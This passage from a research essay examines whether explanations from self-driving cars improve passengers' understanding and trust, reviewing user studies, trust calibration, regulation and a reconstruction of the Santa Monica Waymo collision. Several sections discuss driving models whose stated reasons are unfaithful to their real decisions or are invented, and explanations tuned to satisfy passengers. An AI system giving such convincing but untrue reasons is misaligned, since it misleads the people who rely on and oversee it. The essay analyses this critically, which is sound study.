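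The captions also differed in ways other than whether they named a cause. For one near miss, the what caption was "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle". The why-not caption was more than three times as long and explained that a vehicle from the side road had blocked the way and that vehicles on the side road must yield. A third of the quiz was about who had broken such rules, so the why-not group may have done better because its captions taught the rules more thoroughly. The what caption also gives a reason, since "to avoid a collision" is a teleological explanation. Because every group received captions, the study can't show whether any of them was better than none.

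Participants who understood the car better did not come to trust it more. They rated eight statements about self-driving cars, on qualities such as safety and reliability, before and after seeing the scenarios. The changes in ratings did not differ significantly between groups and had almost no correlation with quiz scores (0.04). Most ratings fell, and fewer people wanted to start using self-driving cars. The captions may not have caused these declines, because everyone had also watched the car crash, and one participant said the car should have avoided more of the collisions.

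People's opinions of the captions were a poor guide to what they had learned. The why group gave its captions the highest ratings, but the why-not group did best on the quiz. Across all participants, ratings correlated only weakly with quiz scores (0.19), and the correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

### An app for the drink-drive limit

Psychologists have compared explanations more closely using a much simpler system, an app that calculates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to the person's weight, gender, alcohol intake, drinking time and stomach fullness.

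In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) showed 127 people an app's decisions about whether someone was over the alcohol limit. One group also read counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. A second group read mechanistic explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank five units. (The researchers call only the second kind "causal", although both name a cause.) A control group read only the decisions. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions about new people, without explanations. The counterfactual group predicted better than the control group but no better than the mechanistic group. However, they were more satisfied with their explanations than the mechanistic group and trusted them more.

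Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne followed this with four experiments on 720 people in total. Participants rated the explanations for 16 cases, and then judged 16 new cases on their own. Half used the alcohol app. The other half used an invented chemical-safety app with the same numbers under unfamiliar labels. In the last two experiments, the researchers reversed all the apps' decisions and changed the explanations to match. Accuracy here means agreement with the app, and guessing would give 50%:

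| App's decisions | Task | Accuracy, alcohol | Accuracy, chemicals | More accurate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Predict the app's decision | 66% | 56% | No difference |
| Correct | Decide whether to drive or handle the chemical oneself | 63% | 57% | Counterfactuals |
| Reversed | Predict the app's decision | 42% | 52% | No difference |
| Reversed | Decide for oneself | 43% | 53% | No difference |

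In the first experiment, people found counterfactual explanations more helpful than mechanistic ones, but did not predict the app's output any better after reading them. Counterfactual explanations improved only the decisions people made for themselves, and only slightly.

Even that advantage depended on the outcome. Counterfactuals led to better decisions in safe cases, and mechanistic explanations did so in unsafe ones. In both, the more useful explanation mentioned the danger. For a man who was under the limit, the counterfactual was that an empty stomach would have put him over it, and the mechanistic explanation for a man who was over the limit was that his stomach was empty.

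Unlike the driving study, these experiments controlled for content, and the two kinds of explanation differed almost only in wording. But both kinds name a cause, so comparing them can't show whether naming a cause helps.

### From one formula to traffic

The results apply only partly to traffic. The app uses the same formula for everyone and displays all the facts it considers, so people can apply what they learn from one case directly to the next. Even so, they predicted only about two-thirds of its decisions about alcohol correctly, partly because the researchers had chosen cases close to the limit. A self-driving car also responds to other drivers' movements and to objects that the passenger may not know it has detected. A passenger who hears that it braked for the car ahead learns little about how it will treat a cyclist.

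The poor results for the what-if captions don't contradict the success of the app's counterfactuals, which changed a fact about the person and gave the app's new decision. The driving captions changed the car's action and gave the outcome, so they didn't tell people when the car would choose the other action.

The experiments with reversed decisions are perhaps the most relevant to driving. People predicted the faulty alcohol app less accurately than chance, apparently because they relied on what they knew about alcohol rather than on what they had seen the app do. Most passengers likewise know how a sensible driver behaves. Without any explanation, they could predict what a car that drives well will do, but they would tend to be wrong about a car that has learned something strange, such as braking when the brake lamp is on. An explanation would be most valuable then, but it would have to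 overcome what the passenger already believes.

Warren and colleagues also found that people understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more easily than explanations about quantities, such as body weight. If this holds for driving, passengers would learn more from "the light was red" than from "the gap was 1.8 seconds".

### What recent driving studies measure

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether explanations help people predict a self-driving car or know what is happening around it. None seems to compare causal and non-causal explanations of equal length. A simple test could have half the participants read "the car stopped because the light was red" and the rest read "the car stopped and the light was red". Many people would probably infer the cause from the second sentence too, which would be a useful finding.

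In most studies, the experimenters also write the explanations. Omeiza and colleagues filled in templates by hand for scenes they had designed. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), the researchers wrote explanations for driving videos and presented them as dashboard text and computer-generated speech. There is no planner whose real reasons could contradict such explanations, so they are accurate unless the experimenters deliberately add errors. These studies can show what people would learn from a perfectly accurate explanation, but not from one that a car had produced.

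Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, came closer to studying a car that makes mistakes. They put 48 drivers in a simulator of a partly automated car, which the driver has to supervise. In six events, the car failed to respond properly to a hazard and gave no warning. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, and others saw its planned path, both, or neither. The displays reproduced the car's mistakes, so a pedestrian might have no box, or the planned path might run straight through the hazard.

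Showing detected objects raised drivers' self-rated awareness the most, and the analysis suggests that greater awareness helped them take over. But only about six drivers tested each combination of display and lighting. The displays also don't explain decisions, since a box around a pedestrian doesn't show whether the car is braking for that pedestrian.

Another weakness of online studies is that participants are not in a moving car. Omeiza's participants could study still images in safety, whereas a passenger may have only a few seconds to connect an explanation with a changing scene. *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (Schneider, 2025) used more realistic settings, including virtual reality, driving simulators and rides in which a person secretly controlled the supposedly self-driving car. Lights, sounds, text and other signals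 about what the car perceived and intended had positive effects in three of four experiments, but the fourth found limits when the car had a minor failure. However, Schneider measured understanding with a rating, which is a weaker measure.

The main exception is the CW-Net study by Motional and MIT, which Nature published in 2026, because it measured drivers' predictions in a real self-driving car. MIT News gives the example of a car that brakes inexplicably and blocks an oncoming emergency vehicle. Knowing how a sensible driver behaves is little help in predicting this, so better predictions in such cases are stronger evidence of understanding than a high score on ordinary traffic. They still don't show that CW-Net's concepts caused the braking.

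## Whether explanations make trust better founded

People need to predict a self-driving car because they have to decide when to rely on it. Someone who trusts it too little may take over when it is about to do the right thing, and someone who trusts it too much may be looking at a phone when it runs a red light. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the car and how much trust it deserves. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) adds that this match has to hold in the conditions people actually meet. Trust should therefore rise and fall with the car's reliability in those conditions.

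An average can hide this. Suppose a car drives well in dry weather and badly in snow, and passengers rate their trust in it out of 10. These numbers are invented:

| Explanations | Trust in dry weather | Trust in snow | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reassuring | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Informative | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The reassuring explanations raise average trust by two points, but they also make passengers trust the car more in snow, where they should trust it less. The informative explanations leave average trust unchanged, but only they improve calibration. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* criticises much of the research for measuring trust with one general rating, a measure that would favour the reassuring explanations here.

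Better understanding doesn't automatically change trust either, as the quiz by Omeiza and colleagues showed.

### Higher trust in a car that never fails

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA's explanations on 200 people in the United States. Each person watched clips of two of the four driving scenarios and rated ten explanations of each, some generated by CEMA and some written by people. The researchers had kept only the human-written explanations they considered high quality. On a five-point scale, these scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). (The published standard error of 0.08 would normally give a p-value near 0.05, so the figures aren't quite consistent.) When the screen didn't show which explanations came from CEMA, the human-written ones scored 0.22 points lower, a significant difference.

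The researchers measured trust by asking people how much they agreed with nine statements about self-driving cars in general. Of the participants, 101 responded before seeing any explanations and the other 99 responded afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale in the group that had seen explanations. The largest difference was in agreement that self-driving cars' decisions are predictable, which was 3.10 in the first group and 3.33 in the second. Agreement that people can count on the cars to be correct was almost the same, at 2.30 and 2.32.

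The rise can't be credited to CEMA alone, because everyone in the second group had also read human-written explanations and probably watched the clips before answering. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly trusted self-driving cars more, but they may have liked the explanations because they already trusted the cars.

No group saw a faulty car, so the study measured the level of trust but not its calibration. The same explanations might have raised trust just as much in a car that didn't deserve it. Some participants said they would have preferred more cautious driving, and Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that explanations of efficient but riskier manoeuvres have to overcome people's wariness. Overcoming it would improve calibration only if the manoeuvres were safe enough.

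Other studies have the same gap. *UniDrive* (2026) introduces a model that describes road hazards. Twenty-five people compared its explanations with another model's and chose which AI they would trust more in their own car. They clearly preferred UniDrive's, but that doesn't show whether they would have noticed when UniDrive was wrong.

Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested a self-driving shuttle in real traffic in Germany. Eighteen people rode with a display of the shuttle's driving data and 18 rode without one, for about eight minutes each. Those with the display found the ride easier and more enjoyable and felt more in control, but their trust did not differ significantly from the other group's. The display gave them no control over the shuttle, so their greater sense of control was not well founded.

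### What drivers did after hearing a reason

An earlier study, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), measured driving as well as opinions. In a simulator, 64 students steered a car that braked automatically for obstacles. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

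Drivers who heard the reason, with or without the action, rated the car higher on a scale that combined "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable". Those who heard both parts ran over the edge of the road least often, 1.06 times on average, but had the most negative feelings. Those who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge most often, 2.81 times on average. The messages had no significant effect on the other five measures of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs.

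Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which the car did not control. If so, the message led them to rely on an ability the car didn't have.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested explanations of lane changes on 30 drivers in a simulator (*Tactical-Level Explanation Is Not Enough*, 2022). Ten drivers were given only a turn indicator, ten were given an explanation, and ten were given an explanation and the option to confirm the manoeuvre. The explanation alone had little effect on trust and led to worse decisions. The option to confirm raised trust, but its effects on decisions were mixed.

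Gyevnar and colleagues think the effect on trust was small because the explanations named only coarse causes, such as a lane change or a turn, and they argue for including details such as relative position and acceleration. Their reading is plausible, but with only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The worse decisions are also a reason not to judge an explanation by trust alone.

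### Wrong explanations for correct driving

An explanation can also be wrong while the driving is right. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, recruited 232 people in the United States for an online study of this case. Participants watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, with explanations in speech and on the dashboard. The researchers made three versions of each scene, with identical driving:

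- **Correct:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- **Wrong action and reason:** "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

Each person saw all three versions of nine scenes. After each clip, they rated their comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving, and chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control:

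| Measure | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, out of 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in its driving, out of 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between versions was significant. Confidence in the driving fell by almost half between the first and last columns, although the car did exactly the same thing. Confidence and satisfaction fell further when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash.

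Participants were also less comfortable, less confident and less willing to rely on the car in scenes they considered more likely to cause harm. They were more willing to rely on it in more difficult scenes, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. A wrong reason reduced comfort more in difficult scenes, but less in scenes they thought riskier. When the car also announced the wrong action, comfort fell by a similar amount regardless of harm or difficulty.

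People who already trusted self-driving cars gave higher ratings overall. Prior trust correlated with comfort (0.52), confidence (0.51), satisfaction (0.49) and willingness to rely on the car (0.30). These figures compare each person's average ratings, so they don't show whether trusting people were more forgiving of errors. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars was about the same after the experiment as before, but they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

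The design may have exaggerated the effects. Two-thirds of the explanations were wrong, and people could compare versions of the same scene, so the errors were hard to miss. Participants also only said what they would do and never took control.

### Vague explanations that hide mistakes

If visible errors reduce trust, a manufacturer may be tempted to make explanations vaguer. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested the effect of vaguer explanations on 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator at Oxford. Each person took three rides of about four minutes in a simulated car that drove itself and gave spoken explanations.

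On one ride, the explanations were vague. A traffic light of any colour was called a "traffic sign", a pedestrian a "road user", and anything from a bicycle to a car a "vehicle". On the other two rides, the explanations were specific, so they exposed errors by the perception system, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. There were errors in 1 of 22 explanations on one of these rides and in 12 of 24 on the other. The errors never affected the driving.

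After each ride, participants rated three statements about safety, three about anxiety and one about wanting to take over, on a scale from 1 to 7. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe:

| Average | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
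| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Specific explanations with many errors made passengers more anxious than vague explanations or specific ones with one error. Specific explanations with one error did not have this effect, so detail itself wasn't the problem. Vague explanations didn't make passengers feel safer than specific ones with one error, and some passengers complained that they were hard to understand. Data from the headset's eye tracker showed no link between anxiety and where passengers looked.

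The study always paired each kind of explanation with its own route, so part of the difference could be due to the roads rather than the explanations. But the passengers' comments support the researchers' interpretation, since 25 passengers described the explanations on the ride with many errors as implausible.

Omeiza and colleagues took the 5% error rate from published tests of perception systems and consider it realistic. Reasons written by a language model may be wrong more often. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a 24.1% error rate for the reasons Alpamayo-1.5 wrote in the paper's test scenes. One of these reasons mentioned a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

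### Should a wrong explanation lower trust?

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a display could reassure passengers that the car can drive well even when its explanation is wrong, though they warn that this may mislead people if the explanation and driving systems are connected. Whether a wrong explanation should reduce trust in the driving depends on that connection. If the explanation reports what the planner received, "a cyclist is crossing" is evidence that the car has misidentified a pedestrian when the person crossing is on foot. Passengers can then reasonably lose some confidence in the driving, because pedestrians and cyclists move differently and a mistake that made no difference this time might matter another time.

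If a separate component writes the explanation, a passenger may learn nothing about the driving from an explanation that misidentifies a pedestrian, because the planner might have identified the pedestrian correctly. The passenger would then be wrong to lose confidence in the driving because of that mistake, or to gain confidence because an explanation was correct.

The anxiety in the Oxford study can be read the same way. It was unnecessary in a simulation where errors never affected the driving, but passengers could not know that. On a real road, a car that misidentifies half of what it mentions should make people anxious. A vague explanation would sound the same from a car with a 5% error rate as from one with a 50% error rate, so it would give passengers no reason to trust the first car more.

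### When to explain

Passengers also learn something from whether an explanation comes at all. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two policies for spoken messages in a simulated self-driving car. One gave a message immediately at every event. For the other, selective policy, the researchers decided in advance whether to give each message immediately, delay it by 20 seconds or leave it out. In virtual reality, 41 people aged 19 to 30 experienced both policies from the front passenger seat while they watched the road, used a phone on and off, or watched a video on the phone.

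The figure before each arrow is the average rating out of 7 when the message came immediately, and the one after it is for the selective policy:

| Event and passenger's activity | Selective policy | Interruption | Usefulness | Trust in the decision to speak or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | No message | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 | 5.29 → 4.63 |
| Work zone, watching the road | No message | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 | 5.05 → 4.71 |
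| Emergency vehicle, phone with breaks | Immediate | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 | 5.88 → 5.56 |
| Later arrival time, phone with breaks | Delayed | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 | 4.44 → 4.88 |
| Blocked drop-off point, video | Delayed | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 | 4.73 → 5.00 |
| Slight slowdown, video | No message | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 | 4.29 → 4.98 |

Overall, the selective policy made the messages much less disruptive (2.14 instead of 3.71) but also less useful (3.71 instead of 4.51). The loss of usefulness came from the events without a message. Delaying a message did not make it significantly less useful, so waiting for a pause seems a good compromise when the information isn't urgent.

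Average trust was almost identical, at 4.95 and 4.96, but participants disagreed. Those who had trusted self-driving cars more beforehand tended to favour the selective policy more when rating trust, with a correlation of 0.72. Some participants were glad not to hear about things they could see for themselves, while others wanted confirmation. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event".

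That participant has a point about calibration. Suppose a car detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians and announces each one it detects. If a pedestrian is in view and no announcement comes, the passenger knows that the car has missed someone. If the car never announces pedestrians whom the passenger can see, it stays silent for all 100, and there is only a 1% chance that it has missed any given one. The quieter car is more pleasant, but the passenger can't use its silence to spot a miss. Hamid and colleagues couldn't measure this drawback because the simulated car always responded to the events correctly.

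### Convincing reasons that aren't true

The errors in these experiments were easy to notice because passengers could compare the explanations with the road. This check can miss an unfaithful explanation, which may match the road without being the reason the car acted. For example, the car whose planner copies the vehicle in front might display "stopping for the red light" at 20 junctions, and the passenger would see a red light each time. At the next junction, with no vehicle ahead to copy, the car may not stop, and the passenger may no longer be watching.

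A convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the car made its decision does more harm than no explanation, because it removes a doubt that the passenger was right to have. Tests have already found driving models whose written reasons have little influence on their paths. Developers could accidentally make the problem worse by adjusting explanations until passengers are satisfied, since this tends to remove only the errors that passengers can see.

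Research outside driving gives some reason for concern. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to believe an AI system even when its explanations were wrong. Omeiza and colleagues cite evidence that placebo explanations, which contain no real information, can have positive effects similar to those of real ones.

An Oxford study illustrates how little passengers can tell about where an explanation comes from. A separate model predicted the car's actions, SHAP identified the objects that most influenced its predictions, and the researchers edited the text. Passengers often called the mostly correct explanations plausible, although they did not come from the car's planner.

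### An experiment that could measure the danger

A test needs a sound car and a faulty car that behave identically until the fault shows. The sound car could use the planner that stops for red lights, and the faulty car the one that copies the car ahead. In a simulator, participants would first ride through junctions where a car ahead always slows for the red light, so both planners stop. They would then approach a red light with no car ahead, and the researchers would record which participants brake before it is clear whether the car will stop.

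Each planner would come with one of three treatments: no explanation, "because the light was red" every time, or the faithful explanation. For the copying planner, the faithful one is "because the car ahead slowed". These invented results show what a harmful explanation would look like:

| Treatment | People who brake in the sound car | People who brake in the copying car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
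| No explanation | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| "Because the light was red" | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
| Faithful explanation | 15% | 60% | 45 points |

The difference in how much people rely on the two cars measures how well calibrated their trust is. When the explanation is "because the light was red", people rely more on both cars, which is right for the sound car and dangerous for the copying one. This treatment would probably score highest of the three on a trust questionnaire given just before the last junction.

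The faithful explanation might also fail, because someone who hears "because the car ahead slowed" at a red light may assume the car noticed the light as well. The explanation might have to state outright that the car did not use the light. The explanations being compared should otherwise be equally long and detailed.

Such an experiment would need more people than most of those described above. Detecting a fall from 30% to 15% with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 120 people per group if each makes one decision:

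(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

*Beyond Predictions* (2025) cites a study by Kraus and colleagues on how malfunctions and transparency affect trust in highly automated driving. A test for the danger of unfaithful reasons must also vary whether the stated reason is true, while keeping the scene and wording the same.

Testing one decision at one junction would still not show what happens over weeks of use. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) recommends varying driving quality and conversation quality separately, then observing what people delegate to the car and how closely they monitor it. It also warns that a good conversation after a driving failure could restore people's acceptance before the driving has improved. To test for that, researchers would have to let the copying car run a red light, give some passengers a fluent apology, and record which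 passengers look up at the next junction.

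## What regulators and crash investigators can use

Regulators and crash investigators can demand a car's records and ask the manufacturer to rerun an episode, while a passenger has only the explanation the car gives. The law gives regulators and investigators a good deal of data and many test results, but it rarely requires anyone to explain why a car braked, or failed to brake, on a particular occasion.

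### What the law requires

| Rule | Explanation of a particular decision | Recorded data | Tested behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | No | Yes | Yes |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | No | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR (EU data protection) | Only for certain decisions about people | A copy of one's own data | No |
| EU AI Act | Not for cars | Left to vehicle law | Left to vehicle law |
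| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No general right | As a condition of authorisation | Yes |
| US Standing General Order 2021-01 | No | Crash reports | No |

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer documents its safety concept, an authority checks how the car behaves in a range of traffic scenarios, and the manufacturer keeps reporting on safety once the car is in use. The car must also log events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and system failures. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) finds that the scenario tests evaluate how the whole system behaves instead of how its parts work. In Eriksson's view, approval never settles how the car will behave on open roads, and regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology afterwards while the public serve as test subjects.

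A behaviour test can catch a bad planner without explaining it, but only if the authority thinks to include a scenario that exposes the fault. The planner that copies the car in front would pass every red-light scenario in which a car stopped ahead, and would fail only when there was no such car.

The EU regulation also has an indicative target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that it is hard to prove a system meets such a target. By a standard statistical rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death.

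UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on their own at speeds up to 130 km/h. It forbids collisions that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee and prevent. The car must have a recorder that logs when the system started, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry includes the time and sometimes a reason from a fixed list, such as the driver taking the wheel. An investigator can therefore learn who was in control, but not why the planner chose one path over another.

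People who claim a "right to explanation" usually rely on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this phrase means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. But the duty covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan, and a car's braking decision probably doesn't qualify. A pedestrian filmed by the car may have more success using the right to a copy of their own data, which could get them the recording but not an explanation of why the car acted as it did.

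Article 86 of the AI Act also provides a right to an explanation, but only for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars. Instead, the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including logging and transparency, when it writes new vehicle rules.

The UK's Act requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It also creates inspectors who can demand information after an incident. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object that virtual tests concentrate on avoiding collisions, and so don't match what regulators want to authorise and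 monitor. They outline a framework for judging careful and competent driving more broadly, both in single scenarios and overall.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, doesn't approve self-driving cars in advance but requires companies to report certain crashes. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report, from Miami Beach in July 2026. A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a Waymo car that had already stopped. According to the report, the Waymo car had been "yielding to a pedestrian" beforehand. This is the company's wording and may be true, but the report includes no evidence that the planner slowed because of the pedestrian.

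NHTSA can ask for more once it opens an investigation. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, the agency asked for "a brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each collision or possible traffic violation, along with video synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions of what other road users would do. If that didn't make the car's behaviour clear, NHTSA asked Waymo to include anything else in perception or planning that had influenced the decision. It also asked for causal and contributing factors, and for every related test and simulation.

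This is closer to a demand for a causal explanation than anything in the table. But Waymo would write the explanation, and the reasons given for a driving system's path can sound right even if they didn't influence it. To check them, NHTSA would need reruns in which only the supposed cause changed. Outsiders can't judge the explanation either, because the public file of Waymo's response contains the agency's questions but apparently not its answers.

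### Rerunning a crash with another driver

After a crash, people want to know whether a good driver would have avoided it. Analysts can address that question with a counterfactual simulation:

1. **Recover the paths.** From sensor logs, video and marks at the scene, they work out where everyone was at each moment and how fast they were moving.
2. **Replace the driver.** At a chosen moment, a model driver takes over the car at its actual position and speed. The model specifies how long the driver takes to react and how hard the driver brakes or swerves.
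3. **Rerun the scene.** Everyone else follows their recorded path or reacts according to another model.
4. **Compare the results.** The analysts check whether the model driver also crashes and, if so, at what speed.

The same steps can test self-driving software in a crash that involved somebody else. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) puts the software on the road with a vehicle that repeats its movements from a real crash. It then sorts the runs by their shortest time to collision. Zero is a crash, up to half a second is a near-crash, and more than two seconds counts as free of risk.

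Recorded paths make step 3 simple but can create crashes that would never have happened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives an example from simulations of what a test car would have done if its safety driver had not taken over. The simulated car slows down, but the vehicle behind keeps following its recorded path and drives straight through it. A real driver would probably have slowed too.

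Step 2 usually matters most. UN Regulation 157 uses a simulated skilled and attentive driver to separate preventable from unpreventable collisions in three types of scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) shows that the result depends on how analysts turn these scenarios into numbers, and that the size of this effect depends on the driver model and the test criteria. Whether a collision counts as preventable therefore depends partly on modelling choices.

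Waymo has its own model driver, NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no real driver performs at this level, because everyone looks away from the road at times. The model also has an advantage over any attentive human, because the software tries braking, swerving left and swerving right and keeps whichever turns out best, while a person has to choose without knowing the result.

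Waymo tested NIEON, a model driver, on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. According to The Robot Report, NIEON prevented 62% of them and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's self-driving software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

These results are good evidence about Waymo's reactions in emergencies, but they leave two gaps for a crash investigator. Kusano and colleagues compare the car with the model across groups of similar scenarios because they consider it impractical to beat the model in every variation, whereas an investigator has only one variation to explain. The tests also cover only cases in which the car has to respond to another road user's surprising action, and they don't measure whether a better driver would have expected it.

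### The collision in Santa Monica

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report released in March, gives the official account so far. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, five vehicles were queueing at a stop sign by an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, moved to its front and hurried into the road between it and the SUV ahead. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries. By September the NTSB had not published a probable cause.

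NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the car and from a school camera, instead places the SUV in the queue. A rerun of the crash has to get the SUV's position right, because it determines when a driver could first have seen her.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, it adds, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact, so both impact speeds come from Waymo.

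The comparison presumably starts the human at 17 mph as well. Some simple physics shows how much depends on that assumption. Braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed:

impact speed² = starting speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

By Waymo's figures, braking reduced the square of the car's speed in mph by 17² − 6² = 253. A car starting at 15 mph has a squared speed of 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her. The crash site had a 25 mph limit, so 17 mph was legal. But the car had just left a 15 mph zone, which ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give the car's speed inside that zone.

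A similar calculation works for the human driver. Waymo (2023), in an article on speeding, illustrated stopping distances with a reaction time of 0.7 seconds and braking at 0.6 g, or about 5.9 metres per second squared. With those values, a driver who starts at 17 mph and hits the girl at 14 mph must have seen her about 6.9 metres before the point of impact. The table keeps that distance and changes only the starting speed:

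| Starting speed | Distance covered before braking | Result for the attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 5.3 m | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 4.7 m | Hits her at about 10 mph |
| 12 mph | 3.8 m | Stops 0.7 m short |
| 10 mph | 3.1 m | Stops 2.1 m short |

Waymo's car did better than an attentive driver would have at the same speed, 17 mph, or at 15 mph. It did worse than a driver at 12 mph, who would have reacted more slowly but not hit the girl. A driver at just under 14 mph would have done about as well as the car. These figures are rough because they ignore the time brakes take to reach full force and assume that the girl appears at the same distance ahead. A driver who had slowed down earlier would have been further back when she came out, and would have had even more room.

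Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the car should be compared with a driver who slows down or otherwise adjusts to visible risks. Near a school at drop-off time, one such risk is a child stepping out between vehicles. A model like NIEON applies only once the child is in view, so it leaves out any caution the car should have shown earlier. Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver might have taken another route. He also noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

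His argument is convincing about what the comparison omits, but it doesn't establish how slow is slow enough. Someone can always name a speed low enough to have avoided the collision, since almost any car could have stopped for her at walking pace. Investigators could make the standard less arbitrary by measuring how fast careful drivers pass that school at 8:30 in the morning. Waymo's comparison is too generous to its car if most of them drive at 12 mph, but if they drive at 20 mph, the car was already more careful than they are.

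Neither comparison explains why the car was doing 17 mph. The planner may have held its speed below the limit because of the school, or the car may have been accelerating after its last turn. Koopman assumes that Waymo would have mentioned any extra caution, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that there was none. Waymo could test this by replaying the approach without the children and the queue, and again with the school zones deleted from the car's map. If the planned speed rose in either replay, the car had been making some allowance for the school. If it stayed the same in both, the school had probably made no difference to the car's speed.

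NHTSA could use that answer directly because, according to its notice, it is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". The agency has already asked Waymo about part of this, including how the company maps school zones, chooses speeds in them and detects groups of children.

### Who holds the model and the data

Waymo based its public conclusion about the Santa Monica crash on data from its own car and its own model of a human driver. The conclusion may be right, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she came out from behind the vehicle. NHTSA asked for all video from 30 seconds before contact. The NTSB can use the school's camera footage to check the movements without relying on Waymo, but that footage can't show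 what the car's planner computed.

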